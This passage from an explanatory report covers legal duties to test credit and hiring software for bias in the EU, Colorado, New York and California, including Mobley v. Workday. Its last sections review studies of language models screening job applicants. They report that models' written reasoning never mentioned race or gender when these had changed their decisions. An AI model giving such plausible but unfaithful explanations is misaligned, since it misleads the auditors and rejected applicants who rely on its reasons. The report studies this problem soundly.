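For credit scoring, the provider decides whether its system complies, without an outside assessor. Like the old Colorado law, the EU Act offers a presumption to those who follow a recognised method. If a provider applies the official European technical standards, its system will be presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. The standards could settle questions that the Act leaves open, such as which groups to compare, but they are late, and the EU gave this as one reason for postponing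 the duties.

### Permission to use sensitive data

To test its model by ethnicity, the provider needs data on people's ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as sensitive and forbids organisations to use unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not in this category, so the provider can test for those differences more easily.

Article 10(5) of the original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved this exception to a new Article 4a. A provider may use sensitive data only if it cannot detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, record why it needed the data, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the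 retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Article 4a also extends the permission to deployers, so the lender could test the model on its own applicants, but the article does not "create any obligation" to do so. The permission is already in force, more than a year before the provider's duty to test begins, because the EU wanted providers to be able to prepare.

One condition, which bars the organisation from transferring the sensitive data to other parties or letting them see it, may make independent testing difficult. Read strictly, it would stop the lender from giving applicants' ethnicity to the provider or an outside researcher, though an auditor working on the lender's behalf might not count as another party. The lender might avoid the problem by sharing only totals, as Amsterdam did with journalists.

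The permission also does not supply the missing answers. If most applicants have never stated their ethnicity, the lender has the same difficulty as the Department for Work and Pensions.

### What the European lender must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The lender must:

- use the model according to the provider's instructions and assign trained people to oversee it;
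- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor how the model works, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using the model.

None of these duties expressly requires the lender to compare approval rates between groups. What the lender monitors depends largely on the provider's instructions. A lender breaks the law if it ignores an instruction to check approval rates by sex every quarter, but without such an instruction it may never check them. Banks can also satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them under financial services law.

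Article 27 requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The lender would have to describe how it will use the model, which groups the model is likely to affect, what specific harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the model, and what the lender will do if the harm occurs. It must then send the results to the regulator. The assessment resembles those that British public bodies wrote under the race duty and has a similar limitation, because the lender must consider the risk of discrimination but does not have to measure it.

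Few private companies have to complete an assessment under Article 27. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a legal commentary, explains that the duty applies to public authorities, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The supermarket's ranking program would be high-risk because the supermarket uses it for hiring, but the supermarket would not have to complete an assessment.

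### If the European lender finds bias

Suppose the lender voluntarily tests the model and finds the gap in approval rates. If the lender has reason to think the model puts people's fundamental rights at risk, it must stop using the model and inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay. If the model has already led to a breach of discrimination law, the lender must immediately report the breach as a serious incident. The provider must then correct or withdraw the model, and the regulator can order it to do so.

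Deployers that breach Article 26 can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The list of breaches that carry this fine omits Article 27, so the penalty for skipping a fundamental rights impact assessment depends on national law.

These consequences are much stronger than those in Colorado or New York. But the lender has to act only when it has grounds for concern, and its duties do not clearly require it to look for such grounds. A cautious lawyer might advise against an optional test, since a bad result would oblige the lender to stop using a model it has paid for.

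The public will not see the technical file or the lender's assessment. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the model's role in the decision, but the explanation would not include comparisons with other people. Under Article 77, national equality bodies can obtain the documents through the regulator if they need them to do their work, and can ask the regulator to arrange a test if the documents are not enough. The Commission for Racial Equality, by contrast, could not serve a compliance notice on a private lender.

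### The European timetable

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation set two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, hiring, education and the other uses listed in the Act;
- 2 August 2028 for AI systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

The amending regulation kept the original deadline of 2 August 2030 for existing systems intended for public authorities. Existing systems used by private organisations have no deadline. If a system was on the market before the starting date, the Act will not apply to it unless its design changes significantly. Under the amending regulation's preamble, a system counts as on the market from the date the provider sold the first copy. If a software company first sold its credit-scoring model in 2026, a lender could buy another copy in 2029 and neither would owe the new duties,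 provided the design had stayed the same.

This rule spares companies the cost of documenting old systems that may have few problems. It also gives providers a reason to sell a first copy before December 2027 and then avoid major changes. A provider that redesigned an old model to make it fairer could have to comply with the whole Act, while one that left the bias alone would not. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply to both.

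### Cost, vagueness and duplication

Businesses object that these duties are expensive. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. If a lender had to pay the higher figure in a single year, it would cost about 40 cents per applicant with 100,000 applicants a year, or about €81 per applicant with 500. The provider can spread its costs over many customers, and the 2026 amendments allow smaller companies to write a simpler technical file. So cost is a good argument for adjusting the duties to a company's size, but a weak one for exempting large lenders.

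In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado has not published an estimate of what its rules will cost. The Chamber wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that the phrase is undefined and the promise is not binding. The complaint about timing is reasonable because the detailed rules were still in draft at the end of October, although companies have known the main duties since May and the law usually gives them 60 days to correct a violation.

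Vagueness is a more serious problem for bias testing. A lender can't tell from "reasonable care" in the old Colorado law or "appropriate measures" in the EU Act whether an impact ratio of 0.7 is acceptable. A fixed threshold would be clearer, but it would fail some fair models by chance in small samples and might excuse a lender that could easily do better. Technical standards can give companies a method to follow without imposing one threshold on every use. Until those standards exist, the companies' complaint about vagueness is reasonable. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only delayed the requirements. The delay does give more time to develop the missing standards, but it won't make the duties any lighter when they begin.

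Banks are particularly worried about duplication. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups fear conflicts between Colorado's draft rules and existing laws. The legislature has addressed part of this by letting a lender that already has to explain a refusal under federal credit law use the same notice for both purposes, if it contains everything the state requires. In the EU, a lender can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment. These measures sensibly reduce paperwork, but existing notices are not a reason to skip testing, because a notice explains one refusal while a test compares thousands of decisions.

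### Companies that assess themselves

Critics in civil society have the opposite concern, that self-assessment leaves companies in control of the evidence. The provider of a credit-scoring model chooses the groups to compare, runs the test and declares that the model complies, and the public cannot check its work. Providers of some other systems on the high-risk list can decide that their system is not high-risk. They must document that decision and register the system, which is more than New York requires of employers that decide they are exempt. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, such as credit-scoring models.

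Colorado's new law requires even less evidence. In October, EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging the attorney general to strengthen the draft rules. He can clarify the duties in the statute, but he would struggle to use rules to restore the impact assessments that the legislature removed.

Supporters of self-assessment can reply that outside auditors are not always independent or well informed, as New York's experience shows. Europe also has too few approved assessors, and requiring one for every system could cause further delays. Self-assessment lets a regulator examine the riskiest or most suspicious files and leave the rest. This works only if companies expect somebody to read their files and act on any problems. The Department of Health had little reason to expect this after its first defective schemes brought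 no sanction.

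## Claims after the harm: Mobley v. Workday and California's rules on bias testing

The main alternative to a positive duty is to prohibit discrimination and let people who suffer it sue, so that companies test their software for fear of losing. A company may assess its own software more carefully if it expects a claimant's lawyer to read the assessment. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software that began in California in 2023, shows how well this approach works.

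### The argument for relying on liability

Liability avoids several problems that weakened the advance duties. Legislators do not have to choose a formula or decide how much influence a tool must have before an audit is required. A shop with forty applicants a year does not have to pay for an audit that covers too few people to yield a meaningful result. A company with excellent paperwork and a biased program can still lose in court, whereas a British public body could meet its duty by considering the bias and changing nothing. Lawyers who are paid when they win also have a stronger reason to look for violations than New York City's enforcement department, which rarely looked without a complaint.

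But the threat works only if a successful claim is likely enough. Suppose the supermarket could test and correct its ranking program for $50,000. There is a 10 per cent chance that the program discriminates unlawfully, and losing a lawsuit over it would cost $5 million. If *q* is the chance that applicants harmed by a discriminatory program would sue and win, the expected cost of not testing is:

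0.10 × *q* × $5,000,000 = $500,000 × *q*

Testing saves the company money only if *q* is more than 10 per cent. If *q* is 1 per cent, the expected cost of doing nothing is $5,000, so a company that cared only about money would not test, even though the harm to applicants is the same as when *q* is higher.

### Mobley's claim

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. One job at Hewlett Packard had requirements that matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. His CV listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black college, so software could have inferred his race and approximate age.

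Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. He alleged that its screening tools had learned from biased data and disadvantaged applicants who were Black, over 40 or disabled. Workday denies this, saying that its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* attributes the dismissal to his failure to show that Workday might be an employment agency, a type of organisation that federal discrimination law covers.

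Mobley's second attempt succeeded in part. Federal law defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and Judge Rita Lin held that this could cover a software provider. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she reasoned that an agent is someone to whom an employer has delegated one of its traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants, whether the agent uses people or software to perform it. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the employer chose the rule. Mobley, by contrast, alleged that Workday's software took part in choosing among applicants.

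Lin also asked Workday about a provider that knows its tool rejects graduates of historically Black colleges but sells it to employers without telling them. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. Lin reasoned that if the provider could not be liable either, nobody would be. Her ruling matters for audit evidence because it lets claimants sue the provider, and New York's audit law imposes no duties on providers.

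The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate. She allowed the claims of disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination, to proceed. A claimant alleging disparate impact has to identify a particular practice, show a significant disparity and show that the practice caused it.

At this stage the judge had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and Mobley did not need to know who had got the jobs. She thought the number of rejections, their timing and his allegations about biased training data made his claim plausible. The rejections would be much weaker as proof of bias. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that, according to figures the claimants took from a Workday witness, there were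 more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, only about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. But if Mobley was applying for competitive jobs with a 2 per cent chance each, about 13 per cent of people making 100 such applications would fail every time, even without any bias.

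### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) opened it to people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Applicants met this last condition if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer had received the result or the software had rejected them automatically.

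Workday objected that it made no recommendations. Judge Lin pointed to a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job advertisement and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant rated "low" could count as not recommended by Workday. Workday also warned that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might be eligible to join the case. Lin replied that the number of people allegedly harmed was no reason not to tell them about it.

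This was a low standard, because the judge had to decide only whether the members' situations were plausibly similar enough for a court to notify them, and Workday could ask her to reconsider after it had produced evidence. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 did.

Workday kept trying to narrow the case. It argued that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims over age, as federal appeal courts elsewhere in the country have held. Bussing reports in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ended, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

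In September the claimants asked the judge to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the age collective. If she does, the people who joined it will have to sue separately, which few are likely to be able to afford. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

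### What disclosure can reach

In an American lawsuit, discovery lets each side make the other hand over relevant documents and data and answer questions under oath. It can produce far more information than the selection rates in a New York audit. In *Mobley*, Workday has acknowledged that it can see which customers turned on its AI features and, with their consent, the score Candidate Skills Match gave a particular applicant. Its contracts normally bar it from looking at applicants' personal data, but they make an exception for court orders, so this kind of clause is much less of an obstacle in a lawsuit than it can be in an audit.

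With this information, the claimants could compare scores between groups, or compare hiring at the same employer before and after it turned a feature on. The second comparison would help separate the software's effect from the habits of the employer's own recruiters, which an impact ratio cannot do.

But discovery cannot produce data that nobody collected. Workday says that the claimants' expert did not analyse age because the data the claimants received did not include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. The judge has not ruled on these claims. The claimants might be able to estimate age from graduation dates, as Lin suggested in 2025. Still, after more than three and a half years, this age discrimination case may not yet include a comparison of older and younger applicants.

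Workday also points out that the claimants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are fair. Most applications fail, so if a feature cut older applicants' chance of an offer from 8 to 6 per cent, their rejection rate would rise only from 92 to 94 per cent. No applicant could notice that from their own applications. The claimants' accounts are equally weak evidence of bias, and only a statistical comparison could establish whether the features are biased.

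The public may never see such a comparison. Bussing guesses that Workday wants to narrow the dispute and settle before the case creates law that would harm its business. A settlement could compensate applicants without establishing whether the software was biased.

### California's rules on bias testing

California has tried to make companies test earlier by telling them that testing will count if someone sues. The California Civil Rights Council announced new employment regulations in *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), and they took effect on 1 October 2025. They cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making", so the supermarket could not exempt itself as it could in New York.

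The main provision on testing is section 11009(f) of the California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025). It makes "evidence, or the lack of evidence, of anti-bias testing" relevant to a claim that a system discriminates and to any defence. The quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing are also relevant, as are its results and the employer's response to them.

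Suppose a rejected Black applicant sues three Californian supermarkets that use the same ranking program. The first never tested it. The second found an impact ratio of 0.73 and kept using the program unchanged. The third also found 0.73, removed a question about employment gaps that was irrelevant to the job, and got 0.92 in a second test. The applicant can use the first company's failure to test and the second's failure to respond as evidence against them, while the third can use its tests and the correction in its defence.

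The regulations make testing relevant to defences that already exist, but do not specify how much weight a court should give it. They create neither a new defence nor a presumption in the employer's favour of the kind Colorado's 2024 Act would have created. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes testing as an "affirmative defense", but that term normally means facts that defeat a claim if the employer proves them, which is more than the wording supports. If the third supermarket's program still had an adverse impact, the company would have to show that the ranking was related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

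Other provisions make evidence easier to find later. Employers must keep the data that goes into and comes out of their automated systems for at least four years. They must also keep records of each applicant's race, sex and national origin, separately from the application. David Walton, a lawyer for employers, asked in Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* (2025) how a company could audit a tool if it did not ask applicants about traits such as race. The regulations already require employers to keep that information, although some applicants will not answer, and the requirement does not cover age or disability.

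The regulations also treat an agent that screens applicants for an employer as an employer, much as Lin did under federal law. The council left the wider question of AI developers' liability to the legislature, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025).

Walton called the rules "a backdoor way of mandating a bias audit". They may have that effect on large employers, which expect lawsuits and have lawyers to warn them. Another lawyer, Douglas Yang, doubted that a national company would use a tested program in California and a different one elsewhere, so testing could spread to other states. But an employer that does not expect to be sued can skip the audit without breaking any rule. A compulsory duty applies to that employer too, and a regulator can enforce it before anyone has been harmed.

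### Evidence against the tester

Employers also worry that a bad test result will help someone sue them. If the supermarket finds a ratio of 0.73, it has calculated a number that a claimant would otherwise have to pay an expert to produce. If it then takes six months to correct the program, its records will show that it knew about the problem while still rejecting people. Bussing acknowledges that "the problem with looking is that you may also find problems", but she still advises employers to audit their hiring, because correcting a problem costs less than fighting a case like Workday's. She suggests involving a lawyer to "protect the information".

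American law generally lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court if their purpose was to obtain legal advice. A company that tests its program under this protection might correct it, but the public would learn nothing. The protection does not cover the underlying facts, however, so a claimant who obtains the applicants' records can repeat the calculation. And an employer that wants credit for its testing in California will have to show the court what it did.

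Companies reasonably fear that testing will create evidence against them, but this is a better reason to test promptly and correct any problems found than to avoid testing. Under California's rules, a company that avoids testing also creates evidence against itself. In the 2024 *Mobley* ruling, Lin followed earlier decisions that knowing about a policy's unequal effects is not the same as intending them, so a poor impact ratio does not by itself prove intentional discrimination.

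A compulsory duty addresses this fear by requiring every employer to test, so a careful one does not expose itself to a risk that its competitors avoid. New York has shown that this works only when employers believe the regulator will notice if they don't comply.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Relying on liability requires the law to treat unjustified differences in results as discrimination, a principle known as disparate impact. The federal government has turned against it. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

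Trump argued in the order that liability for statistical differences pushes organisations to balance their decisions by race, and that this conflicts with treating each person as an individual. The concern is real, because the quickest way for the supermarket to raise its ratio from 0.73 to 0.8 would be to add points to Black applicants' scores, and it would then reject some white applicants because of their race. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because very few minority candidates had scored high enough and it feared a disparate-impact claim. Firefighters who had done well sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. Amsterdam's reweighting of its training data by nationality is open to a similar objection.

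Defenders of disparate-impact law can reply that an employer may keep any requirement the job needs, even if groups' results differ. If the job doesn't need a requirement, the employer can drop it for everyone without giving any applicant points for race, as the third supermarket did with its question about employment gaps. Since 1991, federal law has also forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores by race.

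This reply is particularly strong for software, because a model trained on past hiring decisions can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed for this reason. Without disparate-impact law, applicants whom such a model unfairly excluded would usually have no claim. The order's objection is stronger where an employer adjusts its results to meet a four-fifths target.

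The order changed what federal agencies do, but it could not repeal the disparate-impact liability for race and sex that Congress wrote into employment law in 1991. Private claimants can still rely on that law, and Lin certified the collective action against Workday 23 days after Trump signed the order. Applicants have still lost an important protection that the commission provided, since it can begin an investigation itself and demand an employer's records even if no applicant suspects discrimination.

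State law still covers much of this. California's regulations prohibit unjustified adverse impact and incorporate the 1978 federal guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, into state law. In June 2026 Lin let the claims against Workday under California law continue because the company has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Workday had argued that the state's law did not protect claimants who lived elsewhere. If her ruling stands, applicants in states with weaker laws may be able to use California's against providers based there. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

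### Whether applicants can know they have a claim

All these laws depend on somebody suing, and a rejected applicant seldom knows that a model assessed the application or how other applicants fared. Mobley was unusual in having clues, because he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the same company's platform and some rejections came in the middle of the night. Someone who applies to the supermarket once and is rejected a week later has no such clues.

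Even the people who joined Mobley's case may not know whether the software assessed them. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications. If that is right, part of the reason is that Workday and its customers hold this information, not the applicants. Notices like those in New York and Colorado would tell applicants about the tool, but not how other applicants fared.

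Supporters of liability can answer that not every victim has to discover the harm, because one determined claimant can start a case and the court can then obtain data about everyone and notify the rest. *Mobley* partly supports this, but it worked because hundreds of employers used the same provider, so one person could encounter its software many times and lawyers could expect a case large enough to justify the cost. A supermarket that built its own program and used it in a few dozen shops would probably never face such a claim. California would require it to keep the records needed to calculate its impact ratio, but not to calculate the ratio.

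## Language models that screen job applicants: where the analogy fails

The Commission for Racial Equality investigated the Department of Health by reading its policies and questioning its officials. Nobody can investigate a large language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in this way. Some employers now use these models to screen job applicants. The employer has the instructions it gave the model, the model's decisions, and any explanation the model produces on request. But the decisions come from calculations with billions of numbers, and nobody can read a hiring rule from those numbers. A language model is therefore an opaque model, meaning that people cannot read its reasons for a decision from its design or reliably learn them from its explanations.

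The 2001 Order made public bodies plan both to assess proposed policies and to monitor existing ones. An employer can monitor a language model much as it would any other selection method, by counting whom the model selects. Assessing a model before using it is harder. An official can predict which groups a rule favouring applicants who live within two miles of a shop might exclude just by reading it, but an employer has to run experiments because reading a model's weights doesn't allow such a prediction.

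### Testing a model with matched applications

Economists developed the main experiment to study human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious CVs with distinctively white names received 50 per cent more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than CVs with distinctively Black names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the method to language models. A tester:

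1. takes a set of realistic CVs and a job advertisement;
2. makes two copies of each CV that differ only in the applicant's name;
3. gives the model each copy separately, with the same instructions, and records whether it would interview the applicant;
4. compares the two decisions in each pair.

The name's effect shows up only in pairs where the two decisions differ. When Gao and his colleagues gave 24,024 pairs to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, it accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs means that the acceptance rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for white-named applicants.

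To check whether chance could explain this, they used McNemar's test, where *b* and *c* are the two counts:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

If the names made no difference, the two counts would be roughly equal, and the value would exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time. A value of 186 is far too large to be due to chance.

The paired test detects whether a model treats otherwise identical applicants differently, so it is better at finding direct discrimination than indirect discrimination. Suppose the supermarket's model rejects everyone with a gap in their employment history, and such gaps are more common among Black applicants. Changing the names would not change the model's decisions, so it would pass the paired test, but its impact ratio, the measure New York uses, could still be 0.73.

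### What realistic details did to the results

Early tests of this kind suggested that an employer could prevent bias by telling the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) checked whether this still worked when the instructions were more like a real employer's. They tested commercial models from OpenAI (GPT-4o), Anthropic (Claude 4 Sonnet and, in one condition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash). They also tested four models that anyone can download: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and two sizes of Gemma-3.

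The researchers used real CVs from information technology workers and changed the names and pronouns. Every prompt given to the model included one of four instructions against bias. One of these explicitly forbade both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them. In the simple version, the model received little else and answered yes or no. In the realistic version, the researchers added the name of a company such as Meta or General Motors, the job's location, and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10 per cent.

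The table shows the results by race for the commercial models, averaged over the four instructions.

| What the researchers asked for | Difference in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt, yes or no | Close to zero |
| Meta's company details, yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| Meta's company details, brief reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| The same, with the top 10 per cent instruction | The difference returned |

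The downloadable models followed a similar pattern. Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 points when the researchers added Meta's details. Average gaps across the study reached 12 points, and some combinations of model, company and instruction produced gaps of 15.

Whenever a gap appeared, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was responsible, but the gaps were about the same size after they deleted it. They did not establish what caused the preference. Such a preference would be as unlawful in Britain as the reverse, because the law also forbids treating white people or men less favourably.

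Removing the names did not solve the problem. In another test, the researchers took identifying details out of the CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured alumni of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over alumni of Georgetown and Emory. The researchers acknowledge that a college can suggest things other than race, but a correction designed to remove the effect of race also greatly reduced this gap.

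### Reasons that leave out the cause

The models' written reasoning did not reveal any of this. Where the commercial models showed a significant gap, Karvonen and Marks searched their explanations for references to race or gender, both by keyword and with another model, and found none. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length before answering. Its decision about a CV changed in 63 cases when the name and pronouns changed, and it did not mention race or gender as a factor in any of them.

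In one of these cases, the model recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same military career and engineering degree. The reasoning for both included about 20 years of experience and a CV that "could be more polished". But the model concluded that Williams's skills were transferable from government work, while Baker's lack of experience at modern technology companies might keep him out of the top tier. A manager who read only the explanation for Baker would find it reasonable.

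Under a duty of due regard, courts rely partly on records of an official's reasoning to judge whether the official considered equality. A language model can produce thousands of such records, all sensible and none mentioning race, even when race affects its decisions.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem with a larger search. Their software used one language model to suggest features that might affect a decision, then rewrote applications with and without each feature and gave both versions to the model under test. It reported a hidden bias if a feature significantly changed the decisions but was cited in the model's reasoning in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, using Karvonen and Marks's CVs for the hiring test.

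In hiring, five of the seven models had a hidden preference for women, and five had a hidden preference for applicants with Black-associated names. The gaps were mostly 3 to 5 points. On loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 points higher for applicants of minority religions than for otherwise identical applicants of majority religions. In its reasoning about one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as acceptable for the other.

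xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a feature related to race in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary explanations, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. Grok's explanations can therefore alert an auditor to a possible problem, but they do not establish whether race affected a decision. In some loan cases, they mentioned an applicant's background but described it as irrelevant, which an auditor could check only by comparing the application with a matched one.

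### A correction inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by changing the model's calculations. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these for text about Black people and for text about white people. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, **u**, along which the activations varied with race. They found the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups on that direction, and then adjusted every activation, **v**, while the model read a CV:

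**v′** = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**

Suppose text about white people averages 4 on this direction and text about Black people averages 10. The correction sets the value to the midpoint, 7, for every applicant, so the next stage of the calculation receives the same value on that direction whatever the applicant's name. The researchers did the same for gender.

The correction reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all. It worked on real CVs even though the researchers had found the directions using short invented scenarios. The models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

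Under the realistic prompt, the correction also raised the smaller Gemma-3 model's overall acceptance rate from 53.5 to 67 per cent. Removing bias cannot fully explain this rise. Even if one group had started 15 points behind and the correction had raised it to the other's level, the overall rate would have risen by only 7.5 points. An employer would have to check whether such a model still chose suitable people.

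The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so the researchers could use it only on the four downloadable models. An employer that sends CVs to a commercial model over the internet would need the provider to make the correction.

### Newer models

The gaps in more recent tests are smaller. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using job postings from real American companies. Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured white names. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Most of them also favoured women. The evidence for a change of direction depends on a single model from 2023, but the results for later models are consistent across eight companies.

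*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applicants for jobs, loans and medical treatment, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons by race and sex. Chance would produce about two significant results at the usual 5 per cent level, so they applied a stricter standard, and none of the comparisons met it. In the yes-or-no hiring test, acceptance rates for Black and white applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points.

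This is good evidence that current models treat matched applicants almost equally when the prompt is simple. It doesn't show that they would do so with an employer's real instructions. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Gao and colleagues gave the models only the company's name, the job title, the location and the date. Neither study described the company's culture or told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent. Karvonen and Marks had also found almost no bias with simple prompts, so the newer results don't show whether the problem they found with more detailed prompts remains.

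The direction of bias is also less consistent than the American results suggest. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred women. It also notes that other work found the opposite, and suggests that the wording of the task may matter. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on CVs written for Singapore. Men whose CVs suggested a Chinese or Caucasian background did better than women whose CVs suggested a Malay or Indian one. A British employer therefore cannot assume that its model will show the same biases that models show in tests with American names.

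Such findings can be provisional. *AgentFairBench (2026)* reported that applicants with names suggesting white men scored lowest in every result that held up, but said a replication was more likely to overturn this claim than any other. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models on the same CVs and other applications and found no significant difference.

### Evidence that applies only to one set-up

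A British public body can assess a written policy once and rely on the assessment until someone changes the policy. Officials may apply the policy inconsistently, but they will know when its text has changed. The supermarket, however, could greatly change how its model treats applicants by pasting a paragraph from its careers page into the prompt, and the manager who did this would have no reason to think about race. The earlier test would be accurate only for the old prompt.

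The results can also depend on whether the model is asked to rank applicants together or rate them one at a time. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average. That was about twice the largest effect of race or sex, though the study was too small to be sure which was greater. If the supermarket's software sent applications to the model in alphabetical order, people named Adams might benefit. A test that asked the model to rate applicants one at a time would not detect this effect.

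The results can also depend on how the tester indicates race. A name, an explicit statement and a writing style may all suggest the same group, but *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that they affected models differently. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), that research used 14.8 million prompts, and both the size and direction of the bias could change with the cue. An employer that tests only names has therefore not tested how the model responds to a Caribbean school or a Muslim charity on a CV.

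An employer also cannot rule out discrimination by deleting names from CVs. *Beyond the Name* (2026) gave nine models CVs without explicit personal details and kept the applicants' spoken languages the same. The models still identified the applicant's background from the rest of the text about 76 per cent of the time.

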